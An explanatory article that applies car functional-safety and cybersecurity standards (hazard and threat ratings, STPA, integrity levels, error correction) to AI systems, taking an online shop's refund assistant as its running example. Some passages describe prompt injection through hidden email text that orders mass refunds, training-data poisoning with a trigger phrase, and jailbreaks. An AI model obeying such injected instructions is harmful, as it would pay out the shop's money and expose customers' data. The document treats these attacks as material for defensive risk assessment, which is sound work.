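# Car safety and cybersecurity practices applied to AI systems: model integrity, data security, access control and authentication

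## How cars are made safe and secure, and what an AI system has to protect

Carmakers keep a vehicle's electronics from harming people through functional safety, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and cybersecurity engineering, which deals with attackers. They adapted both disciplines to cars, where many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), run the brakes, steering and battery and exchange messages over shared wiring. That work produced methods for rating dangers, checking that software is genuine, deciding which messages to trust and stopping a failing system.

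Engineers now try to apply these methods to artificial intelligence in two separate settings. Some AI runs inside the car, where a trained model may recognise pedestrians or estimate a battery's charge. Most of it runs elsewhere, in language models and AI agents (models connected to tools through which they can act, such as email or payments), and the car standards were not written for these systems.

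### Three standards and one brake

The car industry divides safety and security work among three international standards, according to the cause of the problem. For example, automatic emergency braking monitors the road with a camera and a radar and applies the brakes when a collision is close. A car with this function could still hit a pedestrian without slowing down.

Something may have malfunctioned, such as a radar connector that corroded or a control unit that discarded radar readings after a restart because of a programmer's mistake. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers such malfunctions. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard applies to all such systems in road vehicles (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*), and it demands more rigour for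 more serious hazards, on a scale from A to D called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

A car can also be unsafe when nothing in it has malfunctioned. For example, a low sun behind a pedestrian can wash out the camera image, and detection software running exactly as its developers wrote it may miss the person. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of failure, known by the abbreviation SOTIF. It separates insufficient specification from insufficient performance. A specification is insufficient if, say, it omits the requirement to brake for a person pushing a bicycle, while the washed-out camera image is a shortfall in performance. McDermid, Jia and Habli note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers had long assumed a system working as intended was safe, until autonomous functions made that assumption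 hard to keep.

The cause could also be an attacker who got into the car's internal network and sent forged messages that switched the braking function off, while the radar, camera and detection software all worked. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines terms for analysing such attacks. An asset is anything that has value or contributes to it, here the messages that carry brake commands. Its properties worth protecting are confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). A threat scenario is a potential cause of losing such a property, for instance an attacker forging a message. A damage scenario is the consequence for someone on the road, here the pedestrian. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers rate how feasible the attack is and how bad the damage would be. Use of the standard is voluntary,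 but UN Regulation No. 155 makes a cybersecurity management system a condition of approval for vehicle types in countries that apply the regulation.

SOTIF excludes both cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO/SAE 21434 lists only one normative reference, the part of ISO 26262 on the concept phase. A braking function has to satisfy all three analyses because a good result in one is not evidence of a good result in the others.

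Two of the exclusions seem harmless for cars but much less so for AI. SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. Operators of public chatbots deal with such actions every day. ISO/SAE 21434 excludes back-end servers, which make up almost all of a typical language-model service.

### Random and systematic faults

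Functional safety engineers classify malfunctions by cause. A random hardware fault is a physical failure that occurs unpredictably but at a rate engineers can estimate. Skoglund and colleagues mention short circuits, breaks, electromagnetic disturbances and radiation particle strikes. The damage may be permanent, as when a memory cell sticks at 0 or 1, or transient, as when a single bit flips. A systematic fault, such as a programmer's mistake, comes from a flaw in the design, specification or process and recurs whenever the same conditions do.

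Random faults and programming errors need different remedies. If two control units each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing at random in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a trillion. Duplication is therefore an excellent defence against random faults, but it does not protect against a programming error, because both units run the same program and make the same mistake on the same input. More rigorous development, more testing, or a second unit of a different design helps with such errors.

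Faults in trained models are mostly systematic. Skoglund and colleagues warn that systems trained on operating data are prone to subtle design flaws that show only under specific conditions. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same request may produce a good answer 99 times and a bad one once. This is still a systematic fault, although it looks like a random one with a failure rate of 1 percent, because its cause lies in the numbers the model learned in training, which every copy shares. The 1 percent also holds only for the mix of requests on which it was measured, and a new kind of request can fail at a very different rate.

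### Safety and security

The terms "safety" and "security" are easily confused. Chinese engineers have long used a single word, *anquan*, for both, and the British government's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) argues for separating the two, using a distinction it credits to the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system.

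*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes safety from security by intent, using the example of a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against transmission noise, Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*). Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with *S*, and noise will normally cause a mismatch. But an attacker who replaces *m* with *m′* can also replace the checksum with CRC(*m′*), and Bob won't detect the change. To guard against attackers, Alice uses a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Without the key, an attacker has no practical way to produce a matching value.

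The two tests do not always agree. A flood that ruins a server room is harm from the environment that nobody intended. A language model that helps a user write malware harms the world because somebody meant it to. Zhao's formula, which goes by the direction of harm and which Zhao concedes is not a complete definition, puts the flood under security and the malware under safety. The test of intent does the reverse. Usage in AI is no more consistent, since the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, as Lin and colleagues observe, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Intent seems the better guide for choosing a countermeasure, because an attacker adapts to a checksum and noise does not. Direction is more useful for keeping track of who or what gets hurt.

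A security failure can become a safety failure without any part breaking. Zhao describes a developer of automated driving that claims in its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) to have mitigated every hazard it identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on over-the-air updates and installs software that changes the perception system's thresholds. In the braking example, the altered software might require near certainty before it counts a shape as a pedestrian, so the car would brake late or not at all. The developer's claim was true of the software it analysed, but the car no longer runs that software. Zhao worries that reviewers who think only in terms of hazards will ask whether the list of hazards is complete, but won't ask for a threat model or evidence that the signature check works.

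Safety measures can also weaken security. Remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and update channels exist partly for safety, and each gives an attacker a way in. The assurance framework of Johnson and Kelly, which Zhao cites with approval, keeps the work of safety and security staff relatively independent, rather than merging them into a single team, and has them exchange information through an agreed mechanism.

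### What an AI system has to protect

One example is an online shop that runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, writes replies and can issue refunds through the shop's payment system. The shop rents the model from an AI company, which has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the shop's past correspondence with customers.

Each cause from the braking example has a counterpart here. A bug in the payment software can send the same refund twice. The software can also run as written while the model mistakes a customer's joke about wanting the money back for a request. Or an email can contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund every order on the account, and the model can act on it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. Unlike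 car failures, which can kill people, these failures lose money and expose personal data.

According to Lin and colleagues, an AI system's assets include the model, its training and operational data, the computing infrastructure, the intellectual property and the functions the system performs. A more concrete list is more useful for the refund assistant.

| What needs protection | In the refund assistant | Harm without an attacker | Harm from an attacker |
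|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past emails and the shop's replies | Old replies teach a refund policy that the shop has dropped | Planted emails teach the model to approve any request with a certain phrase |
| Model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) | The AI company's model, as fine-tuned for the shop | A memory error changes one of the numbers | A thief copies the weights, or an intruder alters them |
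| Serving software | Programs that load the model, pass it each email and carry out its tool calls | A bug mixes up two customers' conversations | An intruder swaps in a modified version |
| Inputs | Emails, attachments, order records | A garbled attachment leads to the wrong order | Hidden text in an email triggers a refund |
| Tool permissions | The right to look up orders and pay out money | The assistant refunds 500 euros instead of 50 | Someone steals the credential for the payment system |
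| User data | Names, addresses, purchases | A reply includes another customer's address | Someone coaxes out other customers' details |

Each row needs different protection. User data needs confidentiality above all, and tool permissions need integrity. Weights need both, since an altered model may behave badly and a stolen one gives the thief most of what its developer paid to create. Only the row for inputs has no close parallel in a car. A brake command has a fixed format and a small set of legal values, so a receiving unit can reject nearly everything else. An email is free text, and the assistant would be useless if it rejected emails for containing requests.

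### AI inside the car and AI outside it

Car safety practices apply almost directly when the AI is a component of a vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues study a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. The model outputs a single number, like a sensor, and ISO 26262 already lists the ways a sensor can fail. Its signal can leave the valid range, carry a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. The team can trace each failure to a hazard. An estimate that is too low is closely tied to the worst hazard, in which the battery releases gas into the passenger compartment. The team also applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, to the trained model itself.

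Car safety standards apply to AI systems outside the car only by analogy. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, but it can be used as a reference in fields that have no guidance of their own. A shop cannot certify its refund assistant to a car standard, but it can borrow the reasoning. How well that reasoning transfers depends on what one considers the object of a safety assessment.

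McDermid and colleagues distinguish "downstream" from "upstream" safety. Downstream safety assesses a system in its context of use. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people who may move unpredictably, while the same robot in a factory most needs a way for maintenance staff to disable its autonomy before they start work. Upstream safety assesses what a general-purpose model is capable of regardless of its use, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. AI companies assess this through benchmark tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Car engineering is entirely downstream, whereas most published safety frameworks for language models are upstream.

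McDermid and colleagues note that traditional targets for unsafe failures can be one in a million operations or hours, or fewer, whereas tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own restrictions) report success rates in the tens of percent. They argue that how far this is from acceptable depends on the context, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out. They are right, as the refund assistant shows. A jailbreak that makes it write a rude poem causes the shop some embarrassment. The same jailbreak loses the shop money if the payment tool pays out whatever the model requests, but loses little if a separate program checks every refund against the order.

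In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further and argue that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when the field needs the opposite shift. That is sound advice for the shop, but upstream work is still needed because some dangers, such as stolen weights, are not specific to one application. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They add that a shipping regulator, for instance, has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks outside its own field.

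Upstream results also do not simply carry over to an application. Car engineers face the same difficulty with parts they develop without a particular vehicle in mind. McDermid and colleagues recall a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit at each wheel, only at the rear, or in some mixture of the two. They found that covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty because it changes the model's weights. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that this makes all earlier proofs and validations of the model obsolete.

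McDermid and colleagues hope that upstream testing can supply general classes of deviation, and that downstream analysts can work out what each one means in a given application. The analysts already have guide words for this, borrowed from the chemical industry. For the refund assistant, "omission" means a refund that the shop owes but never pays, "commission" means a refund that nobody was due, "too much" means a wrong amount, and "other than" means a payment to the wrong customer. The shop can write that list in an afternoon. Estimating how often each failure will happen is harder, because downstream analysis requires knowledge of the design, and the shop rents a model whose weights and training data it has never seen.

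## Rating hazards and attacks

After listing possible failures, the shop still has to decide which ones deserve the most work. Carmakers use two rating procedures to make the same decision for hundreds of possible malfunctions and attacks. A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) covers malfunctions and produces an ASIL. The TARA covers attacks and produces a risk value from 1 to 5.

### A brake failure

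In a HARA, engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate how bad the injuries could be (severity), how common the situation is (exposure), and how well the people involved could still avoid the harm (controllability).

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
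| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies this procedure for the American road safety agency. It combines speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians into 201 driving situations. In one, a driver is braking hard at between 40 and 100 km/h in heavy traffic when the brakes malfunction and the driver loses control of the car's forward motion. The crash could kill someone (S3), such situations can make up more than a tenth of driving time (E4), and the driver can do little about it (C3). The table in ISO 26262 rates this combination ASIL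 D, the highest level.

Engineers can find the ASIL without the table by adding the class numbers. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any class is zero, there is no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough. The brake failure scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, only this one reaches D, and half get no ASIL. Adding the classes is equivalent to multiplying the risks if each step up a scale multiplies the risk by about the same factor.

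Becker and colleagues also rated a malfunction that makes the car swerve while the driver brakes and steers around an obstacle at more than 100 km/h. The swerve could also kill and is just as hard to control, but drivers seldom perform such manoeuvres. The sum is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so the hazard is rated ASIL B. This rating assumes that the steering works. Becker and colleagues point out that the same swerve might get a higher ASIL in an analysis of the steering system, where engineers could not count on the steering to correct it.

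Exposure measures how often the car is in the dangerous situation, not how often the brakes fail, because engineers doing a HARA assume the malfunction occurs. They can therefore rate a hazard before anyone has designed the part. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the ASIL then determines how rigorously they must work to prevent the malfunction, for instance in testing and documentation. For software, the standard lists development methods and how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL.

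The resulting ASIL is less exact than it looks. Becker's analysts could not agree on controllability when a brake malfunction leads to unintended acceleration, and a difference of one class changes the ASIL by one letter. Language models also do poorly at this task. In the benchmark *SAFARI* (2026), the best model had a macro-F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned classes, of 0.514 out of 1 on severity but only 0.261 on the ASIL, where a simple set of rules scored 0.171. A mistake in any of the three inputs can make the ASIL wrong, which probably explains part of the drop. Some answers scored as mistakes may also be ones on which two engineers would disagree.

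### An attack on the same brakes

The forged-message attack from the previous section already has an asset (the brake commands), a threat scenario (the forgery) and a damage scenario (the car hits the pedestrian). To continue the TARA, engineers work out attack paths, the sequences of steps an attacker could take to carry out the forgery. One path might start at the car's mobile data connection, continue through the gateway between its networks, and end with the forged message on the wiring that leads to the brakes.

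Impact has four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), each rated from negligible to severe. A pedestrian's death, for example, is a severe safety impact. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), engineers have to derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, so both procedures measure injuries in the same way.

Feasibility replaces exposure and controllability. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the example scores that ISO/SAE 21434 offers for rating the effort an attack takes:

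| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

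An attack with a total of up to 13 points has high feasibility, one with 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The hardest step in an attack path sets the level for the whole path. In the worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a path that needs an expert for one step and a proficient attacker for another is rated as needing an expert. If there are alternative paths, the easiest one sets the rating, since an attacker needs only one.

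Suppose the first team to attack the brakes this way needs up to six months (17) and an expert (6), works from public information (0), reaches the car easily over the mobile network (1) and uses standard equipment (0). The total is 24, so feasibility is low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives severe impact with low feasibility a risk value of 3, the same as major impact with medium feasibility or moderate impact with high feasibility. If the team then publishes its method, and the next attacker needs a week (1) and some proficiency (3), the total drops to 5. Feasibility is now high, which raises the risk value to 5 for the same car.

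Breier and Hou found the same instability in ratings of attacks on hardware. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software at start-up. This attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether someone has published a method. An owner has unlimited access to the car, while a thief would have to remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. If the impact is major, the risk value for the same chip ranges from 1 to 4.

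The standard's two other example methods are stable, but only because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low. One is based only on the attacker's distance from the target. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computes exploitability as 8.22 × V × C × P × U, from the attack vector, the complexity, the privileges needed and the user's involvement. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three factors multiply to at most 0.556, so the score cannot exceed 0.91, and everything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou observe that an open debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside an evaluated secure chip.

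Scoring methods cannot rate an attack that nobody has thought of, so *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), provides a checklist in Annex 5. Part A lists threats with examples, and Parts B and C assign countermeasures to them. The forged brake message falls under entry 11.1, malicious internal messages. Entry 18.3 covers devices plugged into the diagnostic port, and entry 25.1 covers unauthorised changes to brake settings. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats, and the manufacturer must also look for relevant threats that the list omits.

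The checklist partly corrects the scoring. It includes forgotten debugging ports and the extraction of cryptographic keys, so a manufacturer must address such physical attacks even if its method rates them all as very low. It also begins with back-end servers, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. Some countermeasures are more binding than others. A vehicle "shall" verify the authenticity of messages it receives from outside, but the manufacturer only "should" consider ways to detect malicious internal messages.

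### The refund assistant

A wrong refund injures nobody, so a literal HARA of the shop's refund assistant would result in a severity of S0 and no ASIL. The shop has to keep the reasoning behind HARA but replace its rating scales.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) adapts the factors used to rate car hazards to language models that engineers use at work. Severity becomes the impact of a wrong output, and exposure becomes the scale of use. Controllability becomes autonomy, which has four levels, from a model that only supports a person's own work to one that acts with no human oversight. A tool that suggests better wording for technical requirements, with an engineer approving each change, is rated low risk, while one that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is rated high risk because they cannot check the answer.

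Controllability translates well to the refund assistant, because an employee who approves each refund can stop a mistake, whereas nobody can if the assistant pays at once. Similarly, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) expects some vehicle parts to move to higher ASILs as automation leaves drivers less available to step in. Exposure translates less well, because Otten and colleagues define it but leave it out of their risk matrix. An assistant that answers ten emails a day therefore gets the same rating as one that answers a million.

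The shop can fill in some inputs from its own records and software settings. Others it can only guess. The amounts below are invented.

| Procedure | Input | Value for the refund assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | Severity | At most 500 euros per refund | Known, if the payment software enforces the limit |
| HARA | Exposure | 30 percent of emails concern refunds | Known from the mailbox |
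| HARA | Controllability | Whether staff catch a wrong refund in time | A guess until the shop tests it with planted errors |
| TARA | Impact | The limit times the number of orders an attacker can reach | Known roughly |
| TARA | Access | Unlimited, since anyone can send an email (0 points) | Known |
| TARA | Equipment | A computer (0 points) | Known |
| TARA | Knowledge | Public (0 points) | Fairly safe to assume |
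| TARA | Expertise | Layman or proficient (0 to 3 points) | A guess |
| TARA | Time | An afternoon to six months (0 to 17 points) | A guess |

The HARA needs no estimate of how often the model makes mistakes, which is an advantage for a shop that cannot inspect its model. If the shop rates a 500-euro loss as severity 2, with exposure 4 and instant payment (controllability 3), the sum is 9, equivalent to ASIL C. If it holds each payment for a day and staff reliably catch errors, controllability falls to 1 and the sum to 7, equivalent to ASIL A, which is two levels lower.

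In the TARA, the feasibility rating depends on the two guesses. If a proficient attacker needs up to a month to find hidden wording that the assistant obeys, the total is 4 + 3 = 7 and feasibility is high. If it takes six months, the total is 20 and feasibility is low. The shop would be wise to assume the shorter time, because wording that works on one shop's assistant may work on others that use the same rented model, and an attacker can rent the model too and practise in private. Breier and Hou describe the car equivalent, an analyst who buys a control unit on the parts market and takes it apart in a laboratory with no time limit.

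Annex 5's entries on insiders, stolen data and insecure servers apply to the shop almost word for word. Entry 6.1, accepting information from an untrusted source, seems to fit the email with hidden instructions, but its countermeasure is to check that the message is authentic and unaltered, and a genuine customer's email with hidden text would pass. The annex has no entry for planted training data, so a shop that used the list unchanged would miss one of the rows in its own table of assets.

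### Khlaaf's objections

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have borrowed such techniques without regard to their purpose. The techniques she criticizes include failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers examine how each part of a system can fail. FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where faults are random and failure rates are measured. Component failure rates do little to uncover systematic faults, which are the kind that software and trained models mostly have.

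The objection applies to the steps that follow the HARA, not to the HARA itself, which takes the malfunction as given. Standards address systematic software faults by requiring more rigorous development at higher integrity levels, including methods such as static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal verification (proving properties of it mathematically). Khlaaf replies that a model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns, so a rigorous design does not guarantee the model's behaviour. An "ASIL C" rating for the refund assistant would require more rigour from the AI company without specifying what it should do. The position has not changed much since she wrote. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks.

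Khlaaf also objects to ranking the harms of AI systems by security scores such as CVSS. These scores rate vulnerabilities, and many harms involve no vulnerability. Her example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data contained too few images of darker skin, so it mistakes a patient's cancer for a harmless mark. No attacker is involved, so there is no attacker's effort to score. She adds that the scores are subjective, and Breier and Hou's results support this. But her criticism applies less to a car TARA than to a CVSS score alone, because a TARA rates impact separately and takes the safety part of that rating from ISO 26262. It fails on the skin cancer case only because that case belongs in a HARA or an analysis of intended functionality.

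Khlaaf's most important objection is that general-purpose models have so many applications that evaluating their risk is intractable. Carmakers assess an automated driving system for an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it should work properly. A system that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model has no such stated conditions. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose.

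### An operating domain for each application

Khlaaf's remedy is to define an ODD for each application and assess the risks of each one separately. Her scheme has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the combinations of these categories and record any hazards they find. They then rate each hazard's severity and frequency, add countermeasures and rate it again.

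For the refund assistant, this is better than assessing the model in the abstract. For example, going through the people involved brings up customers who write in poor German, whom the model may misunderstand more often. None of the earlier lists contained that hazard.

The categories are less like a car's ODD than the name suggests. A car can use its map and sensors to check whether it is still within a limit such as "motorway, clear weather". The category "race" is a reminder to think about a group of people, and no shop would restrict its assistant to certain races. To set a real limit, the shop would have to write something like "refunds under 500 euros, for orders from the past year, requested in German or English". Ordinary software can check the amount and the date before any money moves, but only a person or another model can judge whether an email is a sincere request from a customer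 or a trap. An attacker will also disguise an email from outside the domain as one from inside, a kind of deception that a car does not usually face when checking the weather.

Khlaaf also doesn't explain how to determine likelihood, which she considers beyond the paper's scope. As an illustration, her template rates the missed skin cancers as 2B, critical and probable. Her remedy finds more hazards than the shop would find alone, but it doesn't replace the guesses in the table above with measurements.

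The AI company that supplies the model gains less from the remedy. It can assess the refund assistant as one application among thousands, but its public chatbot accepts nearly any request, so an ODD for the chatbot would exclude almost nothing.

### Looking for unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not use failure rates. Engineers draw the system as controllers that give commands, then ask when each command would be dangerous. Khlaaf considers STPA necessary in addition to a hazard analysis because it can find harm caused by interactions between parts that each work correctly.

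Becker and colleagues applied it to the same brakes. They identified 15 commands, such as "increase pressure to brake all wheels", and combined each with whether the driver is pressing the pedal and whether another system is requesting braking. For each combination, they asked what would happen if the command did not come, came when it should not, came too early or late, lasted too long or too briefly, or was too strong or weak. One dangerous case is an increase in pressure when neither the driver nor any other system has requested it. After merging overlapping cases, they had 159 unsafe commands. They then looked for causes of each.

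Some of the dangerous cases arise when two systems send conflicting braking requests, one for more and one for less, and the controller resolves the conflict badly. This can happen without any part breaking. The refund assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose it refunds a customer for a late parcel, and the next day the shop's parcel-tracking program marks the parcel as lost and automatically refunds it again. Both programs have followed their instructions, but the customer has been paid twice. An FMEA that examined the two programs separately would probably miss this, but an STPA would identify it once someone considered the command "pay refund" when the refund had already been paid.

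The analysis stays manageable because it leaves out how the controller reaches its decisions. Becker and colleagues assumed a competent driver and recorded only whether the driver sees a need to brake, not why. The shop can likewise record whether a refund is due and ignore the variety of emails. Finding causes is harder for the shop. A brake engineer can trace a wrong command to a sensor or a line of code, but if the assistant pays a refund that is not due, the shop can trace the payment to the model but not to a cause within it.

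STPA also doesn't rank hazards, so Becker and colleagues needed the ASIL table to decide which of theirs mattered most. The shop could use STPA to find unsafe commands and the adapted HARA to rank them. Neither task would require the model's weights or error rate.

### Integrity levels and capability thresholds

AI companies already use their own graded levels. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, both in voluntary policies that call for safeguards when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Feakins and colleagues see these levels as a possible counterpart to safety integrity levels, the broader family that includes the ASIL.

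An ASIL grades how rigorously engineers must address a particular hazard in a particular use, whereas a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. If the shop switches to a far more capable model, the capability level may rise, but the hazard's rating stays the same because the worst possible refund is still 500 euros and staff still have a day to stop it. If the shop instead raises the payment limit to 50,000 euros, the hazard becomes much more serious, but the capability level does not change.

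Capability thresholds still make sense, because nobody can estimate the exposure or controllability of a weapon that an unknown user might build. The ASIL scale is also too short for such cases, because its highest severity class, S3, covers both one death and ten thousand. Feakins and colleagues have the opposite problem, because even a negligible chance that a model causes an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, which outweighs any estimate of likelihood. They turn to the British principle of reducing risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This seems unlikely to help, since no cost is disproportionate when the harm is infinite.

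Under a policy based on a catastrophe threshold, smaller harms may get no attention. Feakins and colleagues mention a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and ask whether a system with a wrongly specified goal becomes hazardous only when it crosses that threshold. Integrity levels avoid this weakness, because a car hazard that falls short of level D is still rated C, B or A and still requires some work.

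Feakins and colleagues recommend industry standards for the individual hazards underlying each capability level, much as ISO 26262 underlies the ASIL. They recommend this "despite long-standing reservations" about integrity levels, which they mention only in passing. Those reservations are reasonable. The rating depends on judgements about which experienced analysts disagree, as with Becker's unintended acceleration. A high level is also evidence of careful work, not necessarily of a low failure rate. Khlaaf notes that recommended techniques alone do not adequately eliminate failures even in complex conventional software.

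A high level can also mislead people about what it covers. For the most serious hazards, carmakers use lockstep microcontrollers, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares the results. Breier and Hou report that researchers have disturbed such chips with deliberately induced faults, even though the chips were certified for ASIL D.

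## Protecting weights and calculations from hardware errors

Carmakers use lockstep mainly to protect against random hardware faults, though attackers can also disturb a lockstep chip. The same random faults occur in the data centres that train and run AI models.

### How a car controller detects its own errors

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the groups it belongs to no longer match their check bits. No two bits belong to the same set of groups, so the pattern of mismatches identifies the flipped bit, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip in the same 64, the code detects the error but can't correct it. If three flip, it may change a bit that was right.

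These codes protect stored data but not calculations. Lockstep checks calculations by running the same program on two cores and comparing their outputs. According to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), ASIL D components generally run on dual-core lockstep processors. The second core often runs a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief disturbance hits the two at different points in the program. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one, so the chip can only report the error or restart.

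Checksums protect larger blocks of data. At start-up, and often during driving, the controller recomputes the checksum of its program memory and compares it with a stored value. A watchdog timer restarts the processor if the software hangs and fails to reset the timer in time.

All this has to happen within the fault-tolerant time interval, before the fault can hurt anyone. Many functions can then go into a safe state. For example, emergency braking can switch itself off and warn the driver. The power-steering controller in *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) has to keep working, so it has two separate microcontrollers that can each operate alone.

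### The targets for ASIL D

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for this hardware. Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours. For example, if the safety-related parts of a brake controller have a combined failure rate of 1,000 FIT, they average one failure per million hours.

The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause a dangerous failure on their own, either because they are harmless or because a mechanism such as lockstep catches them. ASIL D requires at least 99 percent, so if the hardware's failure rate is 1,000 FIT, at most 10 FIT may come from dangerous faults that no mechanism catches.

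The latent fault metric covers faults that have no effect at first but leave the car exposed to a second fault, such as a broken lockstep comparator. Another example is a sensor in the steering controller that drifts while still seeming to work. Each microcontroller takes a vote among its sensors, so two that have drifted can outvote the good one. ASIL D requires a latent fault metric of at least 90 percent, so at most 99 of the remaining 990 FIT may stay hidden.

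The third target limits dangerous failures to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) also lists this limit for ASIL D. Engineers divide it among the system's components. In an example from *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, a supplier rates its control unit at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for everything else.

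### What a flipped bit does to a model

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In the half-precision format (FP16), one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction, and the value is ±(1 + fraction/1024) × 2^(exponent − 15). A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits changes the exponent to 30 (11110) and the weight to 32,768.

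| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5005 usually has no effect on the output, but changing it to 32,768 makes it dominate every sum that includes it. Every number between −2 and 2 has a zero in the top exponent bit, and most weights lie in that range, so flipping that bit almost always makes the weight enormous or turns it into infinity or an invalid number.

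The damage also depends on the number format. Training commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, numbered here from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping exponent bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. Flipping bit 7 from 0 to 1 therefore multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

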